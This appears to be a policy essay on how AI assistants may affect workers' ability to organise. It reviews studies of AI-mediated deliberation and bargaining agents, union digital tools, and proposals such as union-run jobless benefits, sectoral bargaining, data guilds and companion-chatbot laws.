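In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, the system's developers (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) warn that its statements might become short and bland if they needed the approval of thousands of people. They suggest working in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would look for common ground at each table, then within clusters of ten tables, and finally across all ten clusters. Residents could check the statement at each stage, but a concern left out of a table's statement would be hard to recover later.

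The system also assumes that people give their honest opinions. Participants in an experiment have little reason to lie, but workers who expect a compromise on pay might ask for more than they want. Tessler and colleagues add that a proposal everyone supports in principle may still fail if people don't trust one another enough to carry it out.

Other critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that Habermas did not think discussion should be steered toward consensus, and that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) mentions evidence that certain groups are much less willing to accept AI mediation, so some people may also refuse to take part.

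AI can also help people talk to one another directly. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an assistant that suggested to one person in a divisive online political conversation how to phrase their messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views, though neither changed their position on the policy.

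A group also needs the losing side to accept its decisions. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 181 people considered proposals such as a $30 minimum wage, and all of them encountered decisions that went against their stated views. Some used a display to hear recordings, collected by an AI interviewer, of other people describing relevant experiences. These participants trusted others more and saw the decisions as more legitimate, but they did not become consistently more willing to engage with others. A similar tool might help union members accept a close strike vote, but it might not make them more willing to talk to each other before the next one.

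### Agents that speak or bargain for people

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) went further and let AI agents take part in discussions while their users were absent. On its public website, an agent interviews its user and keeps notes. It then looks for discussions it judges it has enough information to join, writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks possible group statements. A weekly email shows the user something the agent has done and invites corrections.

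Agents wrote more similar opinions when they worked from their notes than when they first interviewed the user on the topic, although only 33 opinions followed an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Only eight of 91 users revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied, but they may equally have ignored the emails. An employer who receives a demand from 600 workers' agents could therefore reasonably doubt that all 600 workers support it.

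Low and colleagues also found that statements close to everyone's views tended to be vague, while specific ones lost support. This is a problem for bargaining, because an employer can't accept or reject a demand unless it specifies who must do what.

Agents that bargain for a group are still mostly a proposal. Suppose an agency pays 100 freelance translators six cents a word and needs at least 60 of them to meet its deadlines. Each translator's agent could privately ask her the lowest rate she would insist on, and the agents could combine the answers without revealing names. If 35 translators would refuse to work for less than eight cents, the agency could still meet its deadlines with the other 65. If 55 would refuse to work for less than seven, only 45 would remain, so seven cents is the better demand. The agents would put this demand to the translators for a vote, send it to the agency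 and bring back the reply.

This would show translators which demand had enough support, which none of them could otherwise know. But a translator whose rent is due could still accept six cents the next morning, or take a private deal from the agency's own agents. Competition law also often restricts price agreements among self-employed people.

### Data contributors, AI workers and unions

People who use AI systems also supply data that the systems learn from. In algorithmic collective action, they coordinate that data, or their behaviour, to change what a system does. For example, if a few hundred fans place a little-known song directly after the same hit in their playlists, a music service may learn to recommend it to people who play the hit. A small group can have this effect because there is little other data about the song. The group would have much less influence over a chatbot trained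 on a large part of the web, and a company that notices the pattern can discard the data.

Reis wants to extend the idea to the engineers and researchers who build AI, who have used their scarce skills as leverage before. In 2018, Google employees pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a military AI project. Reis proposes working with such employees to design tools that help them examine whose interests their work serves and how they could resist from within. The proposal has not been tested, and employee resistance seems to have weakened in recent years. After reflecting, employees would also have to talk to each other, because an engineer who privately objects to a project needs to know which colleagues would refuse with her.

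Unions have longer experience with digital tools. *Organizing in the Digital Age* (Reiber, Chator and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 American workers about organising through services such as WhatsApp, Discord and Slack. These services have become essential for scattered workforces, but they bring problems with security, too many messages and building trust. AI could easily summarise the messages, but helping members trust each other is harder. In 2008, the British union UNISON set up websites called "virtual branches", which made little difference to participation. Reiber and colleagues attribute this to the project being run from the top instead of by members.

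More specialised tools, such as FairFare and the Shipt Calculator, help gig workers and organisers audit the software that manages gig work. A driver sees only her own trips, so she has a reason to pool her data with other drivers. AI could make this kind of analysis much cheaper.

Reiber and her co-authors use the union organiser Jane McAlevey's distinction between mobilising, which means getting existing supporters to act, and organising, which means building relationships with people who would not otherwise take part. AI's proven strengths, drafting and summarising, mostly help with mobilising.

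### Assistants that put people in touch

Everyday assistants could also encourage contact between people. In a 2026 article, also titled *AI Individualism*, Brandtzaeg and his colleagues call for "hybrid social design", which would combine relationships with people and with AI in socially responsible ways. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) similarly proposes relational personalisation, in which an assistant would consider the social setting as well as its user's preferences, and might help people stay in touch with those they disagree with.

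For the pharmacy technician, such designs might work as follows.

| Design | What she would see | Main risk | What a developer could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | Her union representative's name and number beside the explanation of the overtime clause | The representative never replies | Calls and meetings that follow |
| Matching | An offer to contact colleagues with the same complaint, if they agree too | Her employer finds out who complained | Pairs still in touch three months later |
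| Shared session | A conversation that several colleagues can read and add to | People keep quiet about embarrassing problems | How many members contribute |
| Deliberate friction | A request to write the first paragraph of a complaint herself | People with little time or confidence give up | Complaints sent, and colleagues asked to sign |

The evidence for these designs is indirect. Li's student trial suggests that an introduction can lead to an acquaintance, and the Procter & Gamble experiment suggests that people enjoy using AI more with a colleague than alone.

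Matching would need many users to agree to it. Suppose the technician and two colleagues have all had trouble with the same supervisor, and the system reveals no names until at least two of them opt in. The chance of a match is 22% if each has a 30% chance of opting in, and 65% if each has a 60% chance. All three would also need assistants that can exchange this information, and whoever runs the system would hold a list of complaints that an employer might want to see.

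Petitions on Change.org may have suffered because their authors felt little attachment to them, and asking authors for more effort could help. Corpus and colleagues suggest requesting a longer description or prompting authors to edit the draft. But extra writing would be hardest for the people AI helps most. It might be better to ask an author which five people she will send the petition to. Change.org could test this by showing the question to a random half of authors and comparing signatures. Instead, it has made starting a petition easier, and by early 2026 some visitors to its home page could no longer choose to start one without AI.

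### What companies have reason to build

Companies usually judge an assistant by how often people use it and how highly they rate it. Neither measures whether it helps people act together. In the French trial, for example, people enjoyed conversations that left them lonelier. To test for this kind of help, a developer could turn on referrals for randomly chosen users. Three months later, it could ask users with and without referrals whom they had contacted, whether they had attended a meeting, and whether they had given help as well as received it.

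A successful referral often ends the conversation, which is bad for a company that sells advertising. Enríquez and colleagues add that users may prefer validation to challenge, although good discussion needs some challenge. A company that charges a flat subscription has mixed incentives, because it saves on computing when a user leaves early but loses money if she cancels. Shared sessions could be profitable, because one group member invites the others. Companies may therefore build group features but avoid sending people to outside organisations, and an employer such as a hospital is especially unlikely to want the assistant it buys for its staff to recommend the union.

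Companies can also consult the public themselves. In 2023, OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for people to take part in decisions about AI. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviewed the results and encouraged other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. People whom a company consults usually cannot make it follow their advice, though an organised group might be able to.

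### Agreement without commitment

Even a well-designed system might produce agreement among people who have no attachment to one another. Enríquez and colleagues, who favour AI-assisted discussion, accept that it could produce consensus without the civic learning that makes consensus valuable. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation.

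The objection is most serious when action requires sacrifice. If software finds that 80% of a union branch favours a strike, drafts the demand and schedules the pickets, each member knows the percentage but not whether the woman at the next bench will stay out for a third week. Human organisers can cause the same problem. Reiber and colleagues point out that when paid staff do most of the organising, workers are less likely to build relationships with one another, which limits their power.

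The objection is weaker for tasks that teach people little. Typing up minutes teaches little about organising, and workers who can't follow a meeting without translation learn nothing from it. Refund claims and secret ballots also need much less commitment than strikes. AI could sensibly do the paperwork while members chair meetings, recruit colleagues and settle disputes, though members might spend the time they save on something else.

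A union could test this by randomly giving some branches an assistant that coordinates members and others an assistant that coaches members to coordinate themselves. After six months, it could compare how many people in each branch had chaired a meeting or recruited a colleague, and how many turned up for a 6 a.m. picket. It could also switch both assistants off for a fortnight and see which branches still met.

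## Laws and institutions proposed to keep people organised, 2025 to 2026

*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that American unions pay unemployment benefits. Chatbots can't pay these, so unions would have something to offer workers however good their AI assistants became. Other proposals would change who may bargain over AI, who owns it, or how companion chatbots behave. Most of them respond to job losses or harm to individual users, so they would not necessarily make up for any organising that personal AI displaces.

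### Jobless benefits from a union

American employers pay a payroll tax that funds unemployment benefits, which state agencies administer. Under Solidarity Insurance, a worker could choose to get her benefits from a fund run by a union or by a worker centre, a group that helps workers but usually doesn't bargain for them. The state would give the fund enough money to cover her benefits, and the fund would also help her retrain and find a job. Employers, workers and the federal government would all contribute. The government would certify that each fund belonged to a genuine labour organisation.

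*Solidarity Insurance*, a policy agenda from PERI, a research institute at the University of Massachusetts, would replace 60% of lost wages for at least six months. Strikers and people who quit because AI had made their working conditions much worse could also claim. A tax on AI platforms would fund an extra benefit for people whom AI displaces. PERI cites estimates that similar reforms might raise employers' average payroll costs from about 0.6% of wages to about 2% while the economy is growing. For a worker earning $50,000, that would be a rise from about $300 to about $1,000 a year.

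The plan relies on the first step in the argument, that groups survive partly by meeting private needs. In the first half of the twentieth century, nearly all European countries subsidised union-run funds. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* calls these funds a strong incentive to join a union and stay in it while unemployed. Unions in Finland and Sweden later lost members when a cheaper fund appeared or fees rose.

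The incentive to join a union would be much weaker in the United States if people could use the union's fund without joining and the state's fund paid the same benefit. The plan would then work mainly through contact, because the person helping a worker find a job could also tell her about the union. Britain's friendly societies gained this kind of contact from state insurance after 1911, but few members of the Conway lodge came to its meetings. Hertel-Fernandez describes workers choosing a fund when they lose a job, but by then they have left the colleagues they might have organised with. Asking them to choose when they are hired would be more useful.

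PERI also wants the government to pay labour groups to tell unemployed people which benefits they qualify for and to explain their labour rights in the same conversation. A chatbot can already do much of this, but benefits for strikers are harder to replace. With them, a striker who normally earns $1,000 a week would lose $400 a week instead of the full $1,000.

A few states, including New York and New Jersey, already let strikers claim unemployment benefits after a waiting period, but union-run funds would need federal action. Hertel-Fernandez would prefer that Congress create them by law, while PERI suggests a sympathetic president could reinterpret the Social Security Act to let states delegate the work to unions. A later president could presumably reverse that. In a poll for the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published Hertel-Fernandez's proposal, at least half of voters supported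 the idea after hearing arguments for and against it.

A union that depends on public money is vulnerable to the government that provides it, as Swedish unions discovered in 2007. Certification could keep out a rival like Finland's YTK, but only while officials defined "labour organisation" strictly. Not everyone on the left supports the idea, either. Jacobin's *As We Fight for a Bigger Welfare State, We Should Avoid the Ghent System* (2023) urged American leftists not to copy the Nordic model.

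American Compass, a conservative think tank, also proposes that labour organisations provide benefits and training, but with fewer resources going to politics. In Olson's theory, such services fund a union's political work. Under this proposal, the result might be large organisations that do little to influence AI governance.

### The right to bargain over AI

*Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (November 2026) calls for giving workers the power to counterbalance employers. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, produced the brief with the AFL-CIO's technology institute and two other groups. They argue that workers are best placed to see how AI affects their jobs, and that unions have already won limits on surveillance and protection against displacement.

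Its main recommendation is to strengthen bargaining through bills such as the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act, versions of which passed the House of Representatives in 2020 and 2021 but not the Senate. They would have fined employers who fired workers for organising, and let unions and employers agree to require a fee from every worker the union represents, even in states that forbid such agreements. The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* adds that Congress could clarify workers' right to bargain about AI. Employers must already bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but they can argue that buying software is their decision alone.

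These reforms would mostly strengthen the fourth link, the ability of unions to act as a check. They would help people who want a union but fear being fired. The fee would also protect a union's income if its members turned to chatbots for advice. But neither change would help much if workers stopped talking to one another and never found out they shared a complaint.

The PRO Act's prospects are uncertain. An expanded version tops the AFL-CIO's agenda for the Congress that opens in January 2027 (Gruenberg, 2026, *Labor rolls out agenda for the new Congress*). On 3 December the federation's legislative director defended the bill against Republican lawmakers for more than two hours (Gruenberg, 2026, *AFL-CIO’s Calemine defends PRO Act vs GOP union-bashing*).

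### Bargaining for a whole industry

In sectoral bargaining, one or more unions negotiate with many employers at once, and the agreement applies to every workplace in an industry or region. This could work well for limits on workplace AI, because a hospital that limits monitoring software on its own may worry about falling behind competitors. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that high union density is sometimes not enough to protect workers when technology changes, and that sectoral bargaining can help.

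American law makes sectoral bargaining difficult. The Economic Policy Institute's *Sectoral bargaining FAQ* explains that the National Labor Relations Act treats a single workplace as the normal unit for bargaining, and that unions can propose joint talks with several employers but can't insist on them. The Act also prevents states from setting up their own systems for the workers it covers. Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* asks Congress to lift this restriction for bargaining over AI. Harvard Law School's Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2026) has drafted a model state law for workers the Act leaves out. States could adopt it quickly if the Supreme Court struck the Act down.

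The Act leaves out rideshare drivers, among others, but Massachusetts and California have passed sectoral bargaining laws for them, and Illinois legislators have passed a similar bill. Companies must regularly give the state a list of their drivers. A union gets the list once 5% to 10% of drivers, depending on the state, have signed union cards. At 25% to 50%, it can become the drivers' representative, and the companies must then bargain with it. Massachusetts certified a drivers' union in May 2026.

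The list of drivers' contact details may be the most useful idea here for anyone worried about personal AI. Drivers rarely meet, much as people who take their complaints to a chatbot never learn who else has complained. With the list, organisers can contact all the drivers without relying on chance conversations. The laws are too new to show whether many drivers will reply, but the list addresses the loss of contact more directly than a subsidy does. Some drivers may object to a union getting their details without their consent.

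Sectoral agreements create their own free-rider problem because they cover workers who never join the union. The Economic Policy Institute accepts that most workers in an industry would probably benefit without paying dues or taking part in the union's decisions. In France, collective agreements cover nearly all employees, but only about one in ten belongs to a union. This shows that bargaining can survive low membership when the law supports it, but also that sectoral bargaining might protect workers from AI without keeping them organised. The institute thinks the United States probably needs strong unions before it adopts sectoral bargaining, and that gains can otherwise disappear quickly.

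States can already create standards boards, on which workers, employers and officials set or recommend rules for an industry. The Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2025) wants these boards to cover more issues and involve more workers. But a governor or legislature usually appoints the boards' members, and union members don't vote on the result. The federal government set up similar committees after 1938, and they raised pay in textiles and other low-wage industries until Congress abolished them in the late 1940s. *Politics, Preemption, and Minimum Labor Standards* (2026) is more critical, and describes unions' pursuit of standards through politics as an erosion of the National Labor Relations Act.

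### Works councils and European agreements

In Germany, employees elect a works council to represent everyone in their workplace, whether or not they belong to a union. The employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A council can therefore negotiate over monitoring software even if most of the staff take their everyday questions to a chatbot, as long as some are willing to stand for election.

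In Germany, IBM's group-level works council signed an agreement on how the company introduces and expands AI systems, and Deutsche Telekom agreed with its council that AI must not harm employees' health, safety or fundamental rights. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* presents Deutsche Telekom as a case where both the company and its workers gained, and credits Germany's strong rights to data protection and participation. The model is therefore hard to copy in countries without such rights. American law also forbids employers to dominate or financially support a labour organisation, a rule meant to prevent company unions, so an employer could not simply set up and fund a council in a workplace without a union.

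Agreements on AI are uncommon in Europe. Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025) reports that 20% of surveyed service-sector unions had an agreement addressing AI, while 42% were discussing or negotiating one. The 20% figure comes from the Friedrich Ebert Stiftung, a German political foundation, and is based on only 90 responses, which means about 18 unions with agreements. Unions already working on AI were probably more likely to respond, so the true share was probably lower.

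Union researchers found many more of these agreements in Spain and Italy when they collected a second round in 2025, according to WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* (2026). Under a national framework, Spanish negotiators were to include AI or digitalisation in new agreements. Italian agreements have become more specific, naming technologies such as chatbots in contact centres and setting rules for each.

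But an agreement does little if managers ignore it. Tea Jarc, of the European Trade Union Confederation, told Farrant that enforcement was "very low" and often depended on employees asking managers how the company might be monitoring them. Jarc also feared that many unions could not afford technical experts. Even where the law guarantees representation, someone at work has to notice a breach and complain.

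A Danish agreement is meant to make that easier. In 2024 the union 3F and Hilfr, an online platform for cleaners, agreed that all the cleaners would be employees and that Hilfr would be responsible for its software's decisions. The platform also links to a "digital clubhouse", where cleaners can get advice, elect representatives and discuss their conditions without the company watching. Like the American driver lists, the clubhouse gives scattered workers a way to find one another. A similar link could work inside an employer's AI assistant, if a union had enough power to demand it.

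### Bargaining over data

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy*, Nicholas Vincent, Matthew Prewitt and Hanlin Li propose that trusted organisations negotiate with AI companies for large groups of journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users. A journalist negotiating alone has little power to set a price, because copying a news report costs almost nothing. The organisations could demand payment, reports on how a company uses the data, or limits on what its models do.

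This would create a new kind of countervailing power, and the last of these demands could affect how companies build AI as well as how they share the profits. But information producers who set prices together may break competition law, so the proposal asks regulators to create safe harbours, which are rules that protect such groups from prosecution. It would also need ways to stop companies getting the same information elsewhere without permission.

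Olson's theory suggests that guilds of data producers would work much better for professionals than for the public. If AI companies paid $2 billion a year for the data of a billion users, each user would receive $2, which is little reason to take part. A few thousand specialist journalists might each receive enough to make joining worthwhile, and their work would be harder to replace. Payment also gives data producers an interest in AI companies' success, so a guild might drop its safety demands in exchange for a higher fee.

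Vincent and his colleagues expect regulation alone to fall short because AI companies have a lot of political influence and rules change slowly. That is a reason to add bargaining, but the companies' influence could also stop governments from granting the safe harbours that bargaining needs.

### Owning AI, and being paid by it

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a law that would move half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund, which would pay every American a dividend. The New Republic supports the idea but wants displaced workers to share ownership and control, through employee shareholdings and public stakes in models and computing power. Congress has not passed Sanders's plan, and if it did, shareholders would challenge the law in court.

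Ownership could restrain AI companies even if unions kept shrinking, because shareholders can vote on who runs a company. The New Republic points to Engine No. 1, a small investment fund that won three seats on ExxonMobil's board in 2021 with support from the three largest American pension funds. But in a fund owned by 340 million citizens, each citizen would have even less reason to study a company's safety policy than a union member has to read a contract, so the fund's managers would probably decide how to vote.

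A dividend would also be smaller than many people might expect. If the companies were worth $6 trillion and the fund paid out 3% of its half every year, each American would get about $265 a year. Higher profits would mean larger dividends, which could make voters reluctant to support rules that slowed the companies down.

Cash payments affect people's ability to act together differently than free computing power or benefits delivered through a group do.

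| What people receive | How it could help them organise | Contact it creates | What they would want to defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from an AI dividend | Savings to live on during a strike | None | The dividend and the profits behind it |
| Free computing power | More capable agents for research and paperwork | None | Cheap access to AI |
| Jobless benefits from a union | Income and advice between jobs | With union staff, and perhaps other members | The fund and its subsidy |
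| A grant to a local group | Staff, premises and training | With other members | The group's own work |

American pensioners' defence of Social Security shows that cash does not have to isolate people. But they depended on that payment to live, and a few hundred dollars a year would probably give people less reason to defend it. Computing power looks least helpful on its own, because people who depend on it would have the same reasons as AI companies to oppose limits on assistants. Group benefits create the most contact between people but reach only those whom some group wants to serve, so a government worried about poverty should not replace cash with them.

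In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Lina Srivastava proposes that funders give cooperatives and community organisations long-term money to develop AI, train people and press for rules. One example is Electric South, which brought African artists together to draft AI policies for their own industry. Such groups could give people practice in civic skills, the third link in the argument, and they need no new law. But Srivastava gives examples without testing the results. A group that depends on grants may also listen more to its funders than to its members, much as Skocpol said of the professional advocacy groups that replaced American federations.

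### Laws on companion chatbots

Several governments have started to regulate AI companions. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), enacted in October 2025, requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it was. Companies must also have a procedure for preventing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

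None of these duties concerns the user's ties to other people. A teenager might use the break to phone a friend, but the law does not require the chatbot to suggest it. An earlier version of the California bill would have banned reward systems that foster addictive use and required independent audits, but the final law includes neither provision. The ban might have left users more time for other people, though it too was aimed at protecting the user.

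China's draft rules, published in December 2025, went further. They would have prohibited designs intended to replace real-world social interaction, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that the rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 place specific duties on companies concerning emotional dependency, minors and addiction.

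A ban on replacing social interaction with AI would be hard to enforce. Few companies would admit to intending it, and in the French trial people who enjoyed their AI conversations still spent less time with others. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the draft's reach would depend on whether it applied only to companion chatbots or to virtually all chatbots. A rule limited to companions would not cover chatbots that answer the practical questions about contracts and careers people once took to colleagues. China does not allow independent unions, so workers there who spent more time with friends would still have no free organisation to join.

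A better rule for this purpose might require the largest AI companies to measure whether their assistants reduce contact with other people, and to publish the results. Regulators could then compare designs before requiring any of them. This would be less intrusive than prescribing when a chatbot should refer someone to a friend or a union. Adults could reasonably object to a government deciding how much company they need.

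### Organisations that governments keep alive

A law that keeps an organisation going can also remove its reasons to improve. Hirschman's theory implies that a union learns of its problems when dissatisfied members leave. If the law makes them pay anyway, the union keeps its income, and they have to complain, win an internal election or put up with how the union is run. Employers and officials may then bargain with leaders who no longer represent many workers. This objection applies strongly to compulsory fees but less to Solidarity Insurance, because a worker who disliked one fund could choose another or return to the state's.

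Unions may also support AI when the wider public has reasons to restrain it. American construction unions defend data centres because their members build them. Irish public service unions signed an agreement for 2024 to 2026 which states that national competitiveness will depend on how successfully the country embraces technologies including AI, and promises cooperation in maximising their benefits. Stronger unions will therefore not necessarily lead to stricter rules on AI. Governments that subsidise unions for the sake of AI governance would be funding representation for workers, who sometimes want more AI.

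Courts, regulators and elections can also limit AI companies without the help of mass-membership organisations. A few legislators and small advocacy groups won California's safety law for advanced models, and a New Mexico judge imposed heavy costs on Meta. Experts are better qualified than a union branch to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. If such weapons are the main danger, it makes more sense to put political effort into expert regulators than into reviving unions.

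Rules at work are different because no government could send inspectors to every hospital, shop and warehouse often enough to see how managers use scheduling or monitoring software. A law could give the pharmacy technician the right to challenge a decision made by software, but she would still need to know about that right and believe she could use it without losing her job. A works council or a union representative at her workplace could help with both.
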